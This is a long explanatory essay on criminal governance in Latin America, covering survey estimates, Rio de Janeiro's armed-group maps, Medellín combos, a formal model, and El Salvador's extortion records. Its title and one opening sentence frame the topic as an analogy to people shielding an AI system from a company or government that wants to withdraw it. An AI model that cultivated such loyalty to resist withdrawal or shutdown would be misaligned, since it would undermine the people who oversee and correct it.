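# Criminal governance of neighbourhoods and prisons, the loyalty it buys, and what it suggests about people who protect AI systems

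## What criminal governance is and how many people live with it

Criminal governance is rule by a criminal organisation over people in a place where a state also rules. In a typical low-income barrio of Medellín, Colombia, the neighbourhood gang, or combo, forbids theft, punishes thieves, settles quarrels between neighbours and collects a regular fee. Residents still vote, pay taxes and utility bills, and use public schools and clinics, and police enter when they choose. But when asked who is in charge, residents usually name the gang. Some also protect it from the police, out of fear, loyalty or both. A similar question is whether people who depend on an AI system would shield it from a company or government that wanted to withdraw it.

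The political scientist Benjamin Lessing describes the same arrangement across Latin America in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022). State forces can usually enter these areas at will, though not always without violence, and they rarely stay long. Residents live under a lasting duopoly of coercion, in which both the state and the gang enforce rules. They can use one against the other, and Lessing notes in *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020) that some inform on a gang to punish it for abusive behaviour.

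### What counts as governing

By Lessing's definition, a criminal organisation governs whenever it imposes "rules or restrictions on behavior". It governs its own members, as any organisation does. It may govern other criminals and their markets, for instance by deciding who sells drugs on which corner. It may also govern ordinary residents, which researchers often call gang rule and which is the main subject here.

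Lessing keeps all three levels in one definition because they overlap. Members have families, recruits are only partly in the gang, and a procedure that a gang develops for its own disputes often ends up serving the neighbours. A ban on robbery restrains thieves, but most of its benefit goes to people who are not criminals.

A gang can sell drugs on a street for years without governing it, if it does not care who steals from whom. Lessing also excludes pure extortion, where the only rule is "pay". A group that takes money and in return keeps burglars away does govern, even if the fee is unwelcome. Corruption is distinct from criminal governance, since a gang can rule a neighbourhood without bribing officials, and officials can take bribes from traffickers who govern nobody. Rebels want to replace the state or break away from it, and they often hold territory that its forces cannot enter.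 Criminal groups do not have these aims, and they govern partly because police keep coming in.

Criminal groups vary widely in how much they regulate. Lessing describes some that impose only one rule, a ban on calling the police, and others that regulate dress, hairstyles or religious practice.

A few groups recur in the research. Medellín has about 350 combos, most of which answer in some way to larger criminal organisations in the city. Brazil's factions began in prisons and spread outwards. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) started in a São Paulo prison in 1993 and now dominates that city's poor periphery. The Comando Vermelho came out of Rio de Janeiro's prisons in the 1970s, and since the 1980s it has run the drug trade in many of Rio's favelas, low-income neighbourhoods that residents built informally. The group earns most of its money from drug sales and typically does not tax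 residents.

Rio's militias are armed rackets whose members often include serving or former police. The Fundação Heinrich Böll (2021), a German political foundation with an office in Brazil, reports that they control or tax water, electricity, gas, cable television and transport. In many areas they also profit from drugs.

El Salvador's maras, chiefly MS-13 and Barrio 18, took fees from businesses and residents across the country until mass arrests that began in 2022 ended much of their control. Besides trafficking drugs, some Mexican cartels tax and police whole towns, sometimes with the mayor's help. Jamaica's dons are bosses of poor inner-city communities, mostly in Kingston, and many have long had ties to one of the two main political parties. The Mexican Mafia, a Californian prison gang, taxes Hispanic street gangs outside prison.

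### Counting people in 18 countries

Most of what researchers know about gang rule comes from close studies of single places, usually famous ones, which cannot show how common it is. The best estimate for a whole region comes from *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing, Schouela and colleagues, 2025). It uses the 2020 round of Latinobarómetro, which included two new questions. The opinion survey interviews 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 Latin American countries.

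Interviewers first asked whether there were organised crime, armed groups, narco groups or gangs in the respondent's "municipality or neighborhood". Anyone who said yes then heard a list of things such groups might do there: control robberies and improve security, impose order, extort people or businesses, use violence, or something else. Respondents could pick several. Uribe and colleagues counted a person as living with criminal governance if the answer included security or order, but not if it included only extortion or violence.

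By this measure, 14% of respondents live with criminal governance. National figures range from 5% to 26%, with Brazil the highest. Scaling these answers up to each country's population gives an estimate of 77 to 101 million people. Between 52% and 58% of people in the region live near a criminal group, so most of them do not report being governed by one.

Those totals assume that each national sample is representative of its country. As a check, Uribe and colleagues modelled how answers varied with gender, age, employment and education, then weighted the results to match census data. This lowered the range to between 67 and 90 million people, and even the lower figure is about one Latin American in nine.

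The survey question asked about people's "municipality or neighborhood", so someone in a city of ten million could have answered about their own street or the whole city. Uribe and colleagues argue that most people meant their own surroundings. Nearly 82% of people in these countries live in cities, and almost every city has a criminal group somewhere, so far more people should have reported gangs if they were answering about the whole city. Answers also varied a good deal within the same city, which makes little sense if everyone was describing the same area. The argument is persuasive, although they concede that the Portuguese wording may have drawn more citywide answers in Brazil, the country that most affects the total.

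They think the survey missed more people than it wrongly included, and they have several reasons:

- Strong gangs keep interviewers out or make residents wary. The team in El Salvador needed permission from criminal groups to enter some zones and met "suspicion and fear" when it asked about them.
- Only people who first admitted that a group was present heard the question about what it does.
- The list left out common activities such as settling disputes. It also asked people to credit criminals with something good, which many may be reluctant to do.
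- In Central America and the Dominican Republic nobody picked more than one activity, which suggests that respondents thought they could not. Someone whose gang both kept order and extorted may have mentioned only the extortion. Correcting for this would add at most 4 million people to the regional total, but it could double the rate in El Salvador, Guatemala and Nicaragua.

In 2023 the polling firm Invamer asked a national sample of Colombians about criminal groups "in your neighborhood", listing 13 possible activities where Latinobarómetro had listed only a few. On the activities that best match the 2020 definition, 15% of Colombians reported governance, compared with 9% in Latinobarómetro. Some of that gap could reflect real growth over three years, or the fact that Invamer interviewed people by mobile phone while Latinobarómetro went door to door. Still, if citywide answers had inflated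 the 2020 result, one would expect a question that explicitly named the neighbourhood to produce a lower figure.

Invamer also asked people whether they had to submit to the rules or controls of an organised crime group, and 14% said yes. Some people live with criminal governance without having to submit to it. A shopkeeper two streets from a drug corner, for example, may benefit from the gang's ban on robbery without ever taking an order from the gang. The regional estimate uses the broader definition, so it counts that shopkeeper the same as someone in a shantytown under heavily armed rule. It gives the number of people whom gang rule reaches in some form, but almost no information about how much that rule restricts their lives.

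### More state, more gang rule

The survey is evidence against the common explanation that gangs govern where the state is missing. Among respondents who reported a criminal group nearby, Uribe and colleagues compared those whose group governed with those whose group did not, within the same metropolitan area or rural district. People who reported governance had more confidence in the government, were more likely to think local authorities would listen to complaints, and were less likely to call the police corrupt. They also reported higher incomes.

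A footnote to the analysis suggests that people who report criminal governance hold about the same views of the state as the average respondent, while people who live around gangs that keep no order have unusually low opinions of it. This result therefore probably doesn't mean that gang rule makes people fond of the state.

Because people's opinions about how much state there is might also be wrong, the study used the crowdsourced map OpenStreetMap to count police stations, military bases, schools, hospitals and post offices per head in each district. Reports of criminal governance were more common where there were more police and military sites, and where there were more of all these facilities. The result held in most checks. Excluding Colombia and Venezuela, where some respondents may have had guerrillas in mind, weakened it, and the physical measures then sometimes lost statistical significance.

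Gang rule also extends beyond the largest cities. The estimated rate is 11% in metropolitan areas of over a million people, 11% in those of 250,000 to a million, and 7% in smaller and rural districts.

These findings do not establish what causes what. A growing local economy could attract both the state and gangs, or governing gangs could somehow draw public investment. The researchers favour a third possibility, that police pressure gives gangs a reason to govern, and a study of boundary changes in Medellín found an effect of that kind. The survey does show that, on average, the state is more present where gangs govern than where gangs exist but do not govern, which is not what one would expect if new police stations crowded out local gangs.

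The answers about extortion are just as odd. Of the people asked what their local group did, 32% reported governance, 40% extortion and 46% violence. Only 7% reported both governance and extortion, while 17% reported both extortion and violence. These overlaps are small partly because some respondents named only one activity, but among those who named at least two, 30% named both governance and extortion and 74% named both extortion and violence.

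Many governing groups take money from residents. Uribe and colleagues suspect that residents see a regular fee as different from extortion. In El Salvador, people who paid MS-13 every month called the payment *la renta*, the rent, and used "extortion" only for occasional, one-off demands. If Uribe and colleagues are right, governing makes taking money look more legitimate. But people who pay a dangerous group may simply prefer a polite word for it, and a survey cannot rule that out.

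### Rio de Janeiro's two maps

The newest official count covers only the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro. In November 2026 the Instituto de Segurança Pública (ISP), the research body of the state's security department, published a survey listing 1,530 areas where armed groups operated during 2025. *Cinco milhões vivem em áreas dominadas por facções e milícias no Rio* (Abdala, 2026) puts the population of these areas at about 5.2 million, while other reports say 5.1 million. The difference looks like rounding, since *Quase 1/3 da população do Rio de Janeiro* (Executive Digest, 2026) gives the share as 32.2% of the state's population, or just under 5.2 million of the roughly 16 million people counted in the 2022 census.

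| Group | Areas known in 2016 | Areas known in 2025 | Residents, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comando Vermelho | 272 | 779 | about 2.99 million |
| Militias | 108 | 300 | 917,000 |
| Terceiro Comando Puro, a rival faction | 92 | 274 | 915,000 |
| Amigos dos Amigos, a smaller faction | 76 | 91 | 222,000 |
| Group unknown | 295 | 86 | not reported |

The rise from 843 areas to 1,530 should not be read as expansion. The ISP itself warns against this because its methods improved. Correio do Brasil's *Estudo aponta domínio de grupos armados sobre um terço do Rio* (2026) explains that the 2025 exercise added police intelligence, field visits and drone images, and that 662 of the areas had never appeared on the 2019 map. Those 662 account for the entire increase since 2019. The institute kept its 2016 and 2019 counts secret, so outsiders could not examine them at the time. The areas that changed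 hands are solid evidence of change. Between 2019 and 2025 the Comando Vermelho took 84 areas from its rivals, 39 of them from militias.

ISP analysts looked for barricades, armed men on the streets, gunfire and obstacles to police movement. These are signs that a group is active and able to resist, but the institute says they do not always mean full control. The 5.2 million figure therefore reflects the presence of armed groups more than governance by them, and it is not a Rio equivalent of the survey's 14%.

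Researchers at the Universidade Federal Fluminense and the Instituto Fogo Cruzado, a group that tracks gun violence, built a separate map. GENI/UFF's *Mapa Histórico dos Grupos Armados do Rio de Janeiro* (2024) shows which armed groups control daily life, a stricter measure than presence, across more than 13,000 neighbourhoods, favelas and housing estates in the metropolitan region only. The map draws on some 690,000 tip-offs to an anonymous hotline, according to Rápido no Ar's *Áreas dominadas por grupos armados no RJ cresceram 131% em 16 anos*. The researchers searched the tip-offs for terms that pointed to control of territory, residents' conduct and local markets, and assigned each place to a group accordingly, Brasil de Fato reported.

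According to the map's 2021 data, at least 4.4 million people lived in areas that criminal groups controlled. In 2023 those areas made up 18.2% of the region's inhabited urban land, or about 467 square kilometres. The ISP's areas cover 614 square kilometres across the whole state.

The two maps differ most on militias. Abdala (2024) reported that in the university's 2023 data, militias held 38.9% of the land under armed control and the Comando Vermelho held 51.9%. In the state's count, militias hold about a fifth of the areas whose controlling group the state could identify. The first figure measures land and the second counts areas, and militias tend to hold large, spread-out suburbs. The state's checklist may also be better at identifying drug factions, because militias with police officers among their members have little need to barricade roads against the police.

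They also differ on the trend. The university team's series is the better guide to change over time because it applies the same method to every year. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that the series shows the land under armed groups' control or influence shrinking by 7.1% since 2020, mostly because the militias weakened. But the series uses hotline reports, so a group can control a neighbourhood and barely appear in the data if residents are too frightened or too loyal to call.

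## Why criminal groups choose to govern

Governing takes manpower. A typical Medellín combo has 15 to 40 salaried members, most of them in drug sales. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that combos that charge for security use 10% to 20% of their members to collect the money and provide the service. Many groups do not govern, so those that do must gain something from it.

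Researchers give three main reasons why criminal groups govern. Residents may be willing to pay for protection that the state fails to give them. A gang that expects to stay may look after people because it lives off them. Or a gang may want a quiet neighbourhood because that helps it sell drugs. A gang can have all three reasons, but it matters which is strongest, because each would lead it to respond differently when the state sends more police.

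### Selling protection where the state is weak

On the standard account, a mafia is a business that sells protection, and it finds customers where the law does not reach. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, calls this a "power vacuum" and describes several ways it can arise. Mountains and jungle make some areas hard for the state to reach. Revolutions and collapses, such as the end of the Soviet Union, remove one set of enforcers before another is ready. People in poor or minority neighbourhoods may see the police as indifferent or hostile and stop turning to them. And when a state bans a product that people still want, those who trade in it lose access to the courts.

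Prohibition can leave a trade without state protection even in the middle of a capital city. A Peruvian farmer who sells coca leaves cannot sue a buyer who refuses to pay, and no commercial insurer will cover a shipment of cocaine. Someone with guns therefore has to enforce deals. Skaperdas adds that a gang also has a captive market for its drugs on the streets where it sells protection.

Skaperdas grants that neighbours can organise patrols against thieves, though many will leave the work to others. But they cannot fight an armed gang that wants the same streets, so they pay for protection. Competition between gangs does not lower the fees, because rivals fight over territory instead. Each gang has a monopoly inside its own territory and can charge extortionate prices if residents cannot afford to move away.

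Sicily is the classic case. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, argues that Sicilians had not been able to rely on the law since at least the sixteenth century, and that people who could not trust the courts came to distrust each other. A man with a reputation for violence could then sell an assurance that the other party to a deal would keep its word.

Gambetta's best illustration is a coachman in Naples who complained in 1863 that he had just bought a useless horse. A member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to supervise the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. The year before, he had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one. The coachman called him "a great gentleman" who would have prevented the bad purchase had he not been in jail.

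The camorrista protected his customers and helped them cheat other people, and Gambetta suspects that the cheating was good for business. If buyers and sellers learned to trust each other, nobody would need a guarantor, so a mafioso gains from "regulated injections of distrust into the market". *On the Economics of Organized Crime* (Kumar and Skaperdas, 2008) similarly distinguishes between protecting customers from other criminals and creating the need for protection. Customers often cannot tell which they are paying for. Gambetta quotes Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who wrote about the Sicilian mafia in 1876, as saying that once criminals dominate social life, people no longer distinguish between avoiding harm and gaining a benefit.

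There is good evidence that a weak state helped the mafia spread. In *Weak States*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca study the effects of a severe drought in 1893, which led Sicilian peasants to form socialist leagues in the places it hit hardest. Landholders, estate managers and local politicians there turned to the mafia to resist the peasants' demands, and by 1900 the mafia had spread further in those places. Rainfall before and after the drought had no such effect, so the drought and the leagues probably caused the spread. But in Sicily powerful people hired force against poorer ones, whereas the vacuum view suggests that in a modern city neighbours pay to keep burglars out.

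The supply of protection matters as well as the demand for it. According to the economist Oriana Bandiera, Franchetti and Gambetta both argue that the break-up of large landholdings in Sicily also broke up the feudal armies, which left more men available to sell protection.

Parts of the vacuum view fit Medellín. City offices rarely open outside business hours, and many contract staff do not work between December and January because of the way the city hires, while the combo is always around. When Blattman and colleagues surveyed residents in 2019, people rated the combo 0.57 and the state 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how easy they were to reach and how quickly they responded.

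The timing doesn't fit well, however, with the idea that gangs govern to fill a gap left by the state. Medellín had 1.4 police officers per 1,000 residents in 1983, 2.8 in 1997 and 3.6 in 2017, and its spending on civilian security grew even faster. Yet Blattman and colleagues find that combos mostly began to govern in the early 2000s, as a local retail drug market developed. These dates are rough, since nobody has data on early drug sales. Lessing, who also worked on the Medellín study, elsewhere traces the combos' capacity to govern back to the mid-1980s, but even by his dating, their rule kept growing while the police force grew.

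### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s, warlords in China taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) attributes this preference to how long each kind of thief expects to stay.

A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then have no reason to produce much, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he does better by taking a regular share that leaves people a reason to work, trade and save. He also gains by stopping anyone from killing or robbing them. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

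In Olson's model, the ruler spends on order and other public goods only as long as the spending increases his own income. If he collects a third of any increase in local income, he stops when another dollar of spending would raise total income by less than three dollars, because he would get back less than he spent. Residents would still gain from further spending. He also raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue.

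All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's tax on it, and one who expects no future in power behaves like a roving bandit again. This suggests that a gang boss who expects to be dead or in prison within months will treat residents worse than one who feels secure.

Combos look like stationary bandits in several ways. Many have lasted for decades, their borders are old and well known, and their leaders usually grew up in the neighbourhood. Blattman and colleagues also cite research by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra on eastern Congo, where roving warlords settled down and provided security and justice in places with large mining revenues that were easy to tax.

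But Olson's bandit lives by taxing the people he protects, and some gangs, such as the Comando Vermelho, usually do not tax residents. The bandit also becomes the government, whereas a gang rules people who already have one. Lessing raises this objection to all comparisons between gangs and early states, because real protection rackets grow up inside states that have great power over them. A combo leader cannot stop the police from entering his territory, while Feng had an army to keep rivals out.

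### Keeping police away from drug money

To learn why criminal groups govern, Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 groups during a project that ran from 2016 to 2023. Most of the groups were combos, and 13 were *razones*, the larger mafia-like organisations that supply combos with drugs. The interviewees included about 24 combo leaders and 16 senior members of the most powerful razones. Roughly half the interviews took place in the city's three prisons, where wardens at first announced that some professors would like to meet people. About a third of the interviewees came through the network of a former prison-gang leader who joined the research team.

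Several combo leaders said they governed mainly to protect themselves and their drug income from the police. The researchers had expected fees to be the main reason. The leaders described two ways in which governing helped protect them.

One reason is that an orderly street attracts fewer police. Each time officers answer a call, they may frighten off buyers, seize drugs or want a bribe. Disorder also brings pressure from above for a crackdown. One combo member said that the police station stood across from the gang's headquarters and that officers knew where its drug corners were, but "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work." Combos are especially anxious to avoid murders and gang wars, which bring in specialised units from outside the neighbourhood whose officers are hard to bribe or intimidate.

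The other reason is that residents who feel well treated will not inform on the group. "The community shields you according to your behavior," one leader said. Other leaders said that neighbours warned them when the police were coming, or would hide them.

Combos seem to go easiest on the people who see the most of what they do, which fits this account. Some leaders said that they sold protection at a discount because they benefited from governing in other ways. One member said that the combo left certain grocers alone because they were more likely to report the combo if pressed to pay. By contrast, combos charge bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the area heavy fees and seldom provide any service in return.

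These men were not a random sample. They were willing to talk, many seemed flattered by the attention, and some openly hoped to negotiate with the government, which would give them a reason to present themselves as a responsible authority. The researchers tried to confirm most points with two or three sources but say they cannot trust the interviews entirely.

A gang leader's claim that his neighbours love him is less credible than his claim that he breaks up fights so that he can sell more cocaine, because only the first flatters him. A public prosecutor did agree that combos work hard to win people over and that this makes witnesses difficult to find, but witnesses also stay silent out of fear. The team's own border study found no sign that governing made residents more loyal.

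Leaders had motives besides money. Some took pride in doing the job well or enjoyed the respect. Others described a duty to the neighbourhood, often dating from the 1980s, when their groups had defended it against guerrilla-linked militias.

### The gang's choice as an equation

Blattman and colleagues use a small model of one city block to show how the need to protect drug income could change a gang's response to the police. The gang chooses how much governance to supply, q, and takes the amount the state supplies, s, as given.

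Start with a gang that only sells protection. Its payoff is V = pq − cq, where p is the price of a unit of protection and c is what the unit costs the gang. The price follows from demand:

p = a − βq − γs

Here a is the most anyone would pay if nobody supplied protection yet. The term βq lowers the price as the gang supplies more, and γs lowers it as the state supplies more. The coefficient γ is larger when residents see the two services as close substitutes.

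The gang keeps adding governance until one more unit would earn it nothing extra. Setting the derivative of V with respect to q to zero gives a − c − 2βq − γs = 0, so

q = (a − c − γs) / 2β

In the vacuum view, each extra unit of state governance lowers the gang's governance, q, by γ/2β.

Now add the drug corner. Let π be the illicit rents that the gang would earn if it controlled the block perfectly. (The researchers let π include status and respect as well.) The gang keeps only a share of this, ρ, and loses the rest to arrests and seizures. The simplest version is ρ = q/(q + s), so a gang that governs three times as much as the state keeps three quarters of its rents. The payoff becomes

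V = pq − cq + ρ(q,s)π

An extra unit of governance now also saves some of the rents, an amount equal to πs/(q + s)². The gang's best choice therefore satisfies

a − c − 2βq − γs + πs/(q + s)² = 0

To find out how q responds when the state does a little more, change s by a small amount ds and let q change by dq so that the condition still holds. The changes have to cancel out:

−2β dq − γ ds + π(δ dq + λ ds) = 0

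Rearranging gives the main result:

dq/ds = (λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

λ is the cross derivative of ρ, which measures how much an extra unit of state governance changes the value the gang gets from governing more. With this version of ρ, it equals (q − s)/(q + s)³, which is positive as long as the gang governs more than the state does. δ is the second derivative of ρ with respect to q. It equals −2s/(q + s)³, which is negative because each further unit of governing saves less than the one before. The denominator of the fraction is therefore always positive and affects only the size of the response.

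Whether a gang governs more or less as the state becomes more active depends on the numerator. The term λπ leads the gang to govern more, because a more active state puts its rents at greater risk and makes each unit of order more valuable. The term γ has the opposite effect, because residents who can turn to the state will pay the gang less. Since λ is multiplied by π, the gang's drug rents, a gang with a busy drug corner can respond to more policing by governing more, while a gang with a poor one governs less.

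The following figures show this for a − c = 10, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on Medellín.

| State governance (s) | Gang governance with no rents (π = 0) | With modest rents (π = 20) | With high rents (π = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.03 | 5.82 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 6.05 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4.79 |

When state governance, s, is 1, one more unit of governance would save the gang with high rents about 2.1 in rents. If s rises to 2 and the gang changes nothing, one more unit would save it about 3.3. The extra state governance also cuts the price of protection by 0.5, but the saving grows by 1.1, so the gang governs more. For the gang with modest rents, the saving from one more unit rises only from 0.55 to 0.81. This is less than the fall in price, so its governance drops from 5.03 to 4.92.

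Even the gang with high rents eventually governs less as s rises. Its governance peaks at about 6.08, when s is around 2.7, and falls to 4.79 by the time s reaches 10. That is less than half of what the state supplies but still almost twice what a gang without rents would supply.

Other common formulas for ρ give λ the same sign, so the pattern does not depend on this one. Blattman and colleagues also consider two ways a stronger state could lead to more gang rule. First, governing might bring increasing returns, for instance if residents repaid it with ever more loyalty, but they found no evidence of this. With increasing returns, the q that solves the equation would also be a minimum of the gang's payoff, so a sensible gang would not choose it. Second, better policing might help local trade, and busier shops might then want more protection from gangs as well as police. They found slightly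 more development near police stations and city security offices, but too little to explain how much more the combos governed there.

### Why semi-strong states get the most gang rule

The top row of the table is the same in every column. With no state on the block, nobody threatens the gang's drug income, so it keeps all of it however it behaves. Its only reason to govern is the fees. Where the state is very active, trying to outdo it is not worthwhile. Blattman and colleagues think this is one reason combos do not rule Medellín's rich neighbourhoods, where drugs would sell well but the state has long been entrenched.

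Gang rule should therefore be strongest in between, under what the researchers call "semi-strong states", which are strong enough to create illegal markets and threaten the gangs that run them but too weak to get rid of those gangs. The state is partly responsible for the rents, since a drug that anyone could sell legally would not be worth defending in this way. On this view, the strongest gang rule would be in cities such as Rio de Janeiro and Medellín, which have large police forces and large drug markets, rather than where the state is weakest, as the vacuum view holds.

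The rents also have to be tied to a particular place. A combo cannot move its drug corner to another city, but Mexican traffickers can often choose among smuggling routes. When one town cracks down, they and their violence tend to move to another, so they have less reason to invest in any one town's goodwill. Blattman and colleagues suggest that rural insurgents may also rely less on local income, which may explain why better state services have driven them out in some countries. The theory also fits El Salvador, where there was hardly any retail drug trade and the maras kept little order.

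The researchers call these conclusions speculative because so few cities have measured gang rule. Generalizing from a city block to a whole state is a large step, and a handful of well-known cases cannot justify it. A state can also be semi-strong in one district and absent or overwhelming in the next.

### What the equation leaves out

The model leaves out fear. It assumes that residents pay for protection and that a gang can keep its profits only by governing, but real gangs also threaten witnesses. If threats keep residents quiet at a lower cost than governing well, high drug profits could produce a brutal gang instead of an attentive one. Either gang might keep the police away, but residents' lives under them would be very different.

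The model also has only one gang. A corner that is worth defending from the police is also worth seizing for a rival gang, and Skaperdas expects gangs in that position to spend their money on an arms race with neighbouring gangs. A typical combo holds no more than a few square blocks, so its rivals are close by. The razones help to settle conflicts between combos, which leaves the combos freer to settle quarrels between residents. A gang at war might stop governing or, if it needs residents to watch for strangers, govern more.

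Bribery is also missing, although it is another way to protect drug money. Blattman and colleagues estimate that Medellín has about a dozen combo members for every police officer on duty, and payments to patrol officers are common. These bribes give only limited protection, because patrol officers have arrest and seizure quotas to meet and senior officers rotate often. A former prison-gang leader explained that deals with the regular patrol break down when there is disorder, because it brings in officers who are not part of the deal. In Medellín, then, bribes work better when the street is quiet. A gang that can buy the whole force may not need to keep the street quiet. The researchers believe that organised crime has largely captured the municipality of Bello, just north of the city.

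Finally, the model treats the state's effort as fixed, while the gang leaders govern to change it. Lessing points out that officials benefit when a gang keeps order, even if they take no bribes and make no agreement with it. A police commander short of officers will send them where there is trouble, so a combo keeps its own streets calm to avoid drawing them.

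## Fees taken from residents and aid given to them

Combos that govern mainly to protect their drug money usually charge residents as well. To learn who pays and how much, Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in Medellín in 2019. They randomly chose 2,347 of the city's 14,600 blocks, covering all 223 low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and tried to interview about two households and one business on each. Interviewers listed 17 common problems, such as a mugging, a noisy neighbour or an unpaid debt, and asked how often the combo and the state stepped in. They also asked about payments to the combo and trust in both authorities.

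People answered alone, indoors and anonymously, and the researchers found that most talked freely about combos, which are a routine part of life in these neighbourhoods. A survey experiment and the pattern of unanswered questions gave no sign of systematic misreporting. But when nobody was home or someone refused, interviewers went to another home or shop on the same block, and the survey firm did not record which of the two had happened. If the people under most pressure from a combo were also the most likely to refuse, the survey would make the fees look milder than they are.

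### What a Medellín combo charges

Residents call the regular fee a *vacuna* (vaccine) or, more politely, a payment for *vigilancia* (security). Among those who pay, the median fee is about US$1 a week for a household and US$2 for a business. For a typical paying business, that is about 3% of profits, or 1% of sales, compared with about 6% of profits for city taxes.

About 89% of businesses disapproved of the gang's fee, but only 27% thought it was too high, while 54% thought their city taxes were too high. Most owners seem to object more to a gang charging them than to the amount.

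Although 85% of respondents said the combo charged fees in their neighbourhood, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents in those neighbourhoods said they paid one. Most people who benefit from the combo's ban on theft therefore pay nothing for it. Combos may find it easier to collect from a few shops than from hundreds of homes, and they sometimes spare people who might go to the police.

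Household fees bring in little money, by a rough calculation. Medellín has 2.6 million people and about 350 combos, or some 7,400 people for each combo. If they live in about 2,000 households and a tenth of those pay US$1 a week, the combo collects about US$200 a week and has 15 to 40 salaried members to pay. Shops also pay fees, and the US$1 is a median, so it doesn't reflect the largest payments. Even so, the low total makes it easier to believe the leaders who said that fees were not their main reason for governing.

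Whether the fee is closer to a tax or to extortion depends on what payers get for it and what happens if they stop paying. A threat of punishment does not by itself make it extortion, because cities also punish people who refuse to pay their taxes. About half of the respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay. The other half expected the combo only to stop protecting them, which would make the fee more like a subscription to a security company. The fee is optional in some neighbourhoods, compulsory but broadly accepted in others, and plain extortion in some.

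Neighbourhoods where the combo steps in more often tend to have a larger share of people paying, with a correlation of 0.42. This would be expected if the money bought a service, although a powerful combo might also be better at both keeping order and collecting money. Subscriptions are not always as voluntary as they look. Individual combo members often steal for a living on the side, so a shopkeeper who loses the combo's protection may have reason to fear the combo itself. Residents have few ways to influence what it charges or how it spends the money.

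Combos also fine residents for disputes and offences. Community leaders told the researchers of fines of 100,000 pesos, a little under US$30 in 2020, for couples who fight and neighbours who quarrel. In one neighbourhood, anyone in a fight pays between 100,000 and 500,000 pesos, whoever started it. A woman there who steals her neighbour's plants must return or replace them and pay the combo a fine. A fine of 100,000 pesos is about what a typical household pays in half a year of weekly fees.

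Some combo leaders said they set these charges to discourage people from bringing them quarrels, not to make money. This may be partly true, since drug sales are by far the most profitable business of most combos, but leaders who collect the charges have an obvious reason to describe them this way.

Combos specialise in services that depend on force and that they can withhold, at least in part, from residents who do not pay their fees. A combo can refuse to recover a stolen motorbike for someone who hasn't paid, but it would struggle to keep that person off a newly paved street. Combos almost never build infrastructure or collect rubbish, although at least one installed security cameras for a time. The city already paves streets and collects rubbish.

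### El Salvador's gangs charged more and gave less

MS-13 and Barrio 18 earned little from drugs and lived mainly on extortion. More than 70% of businesses in their territories said they had to pay. Extortion is hard to study because people rarely report the payments to the police. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a large wholesale distributor that wrote down every extortion payment it made.

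The company delivered consumer goods and medicines to more than 36,000 shops and pharmacies across the country. Before a delivery in gang territory, the driver met a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang so that drivers could not invent payments. The team then recorded the amount and the place. It logged 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from 50 cents to US$140. On days when gangs charged a truck, the company paid about US$16 for that truck on average, roughly half the cost of the driver's labour that day.

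Distributors paid gangs for the right to deliver in their territory, and trucks that did not stop there could usually pass through for free. A distributor could not choose a cheaper gang, because each gang controlled its own streets. Gangs charged somewhat more for more valuable deliveries, and more in richer places. They rarely looked inside the truck, and seem to have judged a delivery's value from the shop receiving it.

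In March 2016 the two gangs unexpectedly announced a pact to respect each other's borders, stop attacking each other's members, and settle disputes through a 12-member committee. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed low.

A pact between gangs could lower extortion if they mainly collected money to pay for their wars, or raise it if war had kept them too busy to collect properly. Payments were higher where both gangs were active, but this comparison does not settle the question, because gangs also fight hardest over the places with the most money.

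Brown and colleagues compared how payments changed after the pact in municipalities where the gangs had competed and in places where the pact changed little because one gang had already committed nearly all the homicides. Payments rose 20% to 25% more in the contested municipalities than in the others, and 35% more in the most developed of them. Gangs also made more threats.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each of two gangs chooses how much violence, h, to use against its rival and how much, e, to charge per unit of goods that the distributor sells in its territory. The distributor sells (α − βe)/2 units, where α is the strength of demand and β is how fast demand falls as the price rises. Violence wins territory, but it also makes collecting more dangerous and uses up manpower, which costs the gang φhe. Here φ is larger when the police are more active. A gang that holds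 a share s of the territory earns

s · e · (α − βe)/2 − φhe

Two equally strong gangs end up with half the territory each, so s = ½. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives (α − 2βe)/4 − φh = 0, and therefore

e = α/(2β) − 2φh/β

The first term is what a gang charges when it has nobody to fight. The second is the amount by which fighting lowers the charge. A pact reduces h to zero, so the charge rises to α/(2β). With β = 15 and φ = 1, the values from Brown and colleagues' simulation, and with α = 2.5, the charge is about 0.063 during a war and 0.083 after a pact, a rise of about 32%. This result follows from the model's assumption that fighting makes collecting more expensive, so the evidence for the effect is in the payment records.

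Much of the increase reached shoppers, who may never have been asked for money by a gang member. The distributor kept delivering to the same places but raised its wholesale prices, by 12% for the shop nearest to where a truck paid. Prices rose most for goods that people keep buying when prices rise, such as staple foods, which suggests that poor households lost most. Pharmacies charged 8% more for medicines, and hospital visits rose by 9% for chronic conditions that can worsen without medication.

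The distributor was one large firm with a trained security team, and a small trader might have been less able to avoid violence. Still, few researchers of extortion have records this detailed. For the country as a whole, the fall in homicides surely mattered more than higher medicine prices, but Brown and colleagues warn that truces may also entrench gangs by raising their income.

### Living inside the border

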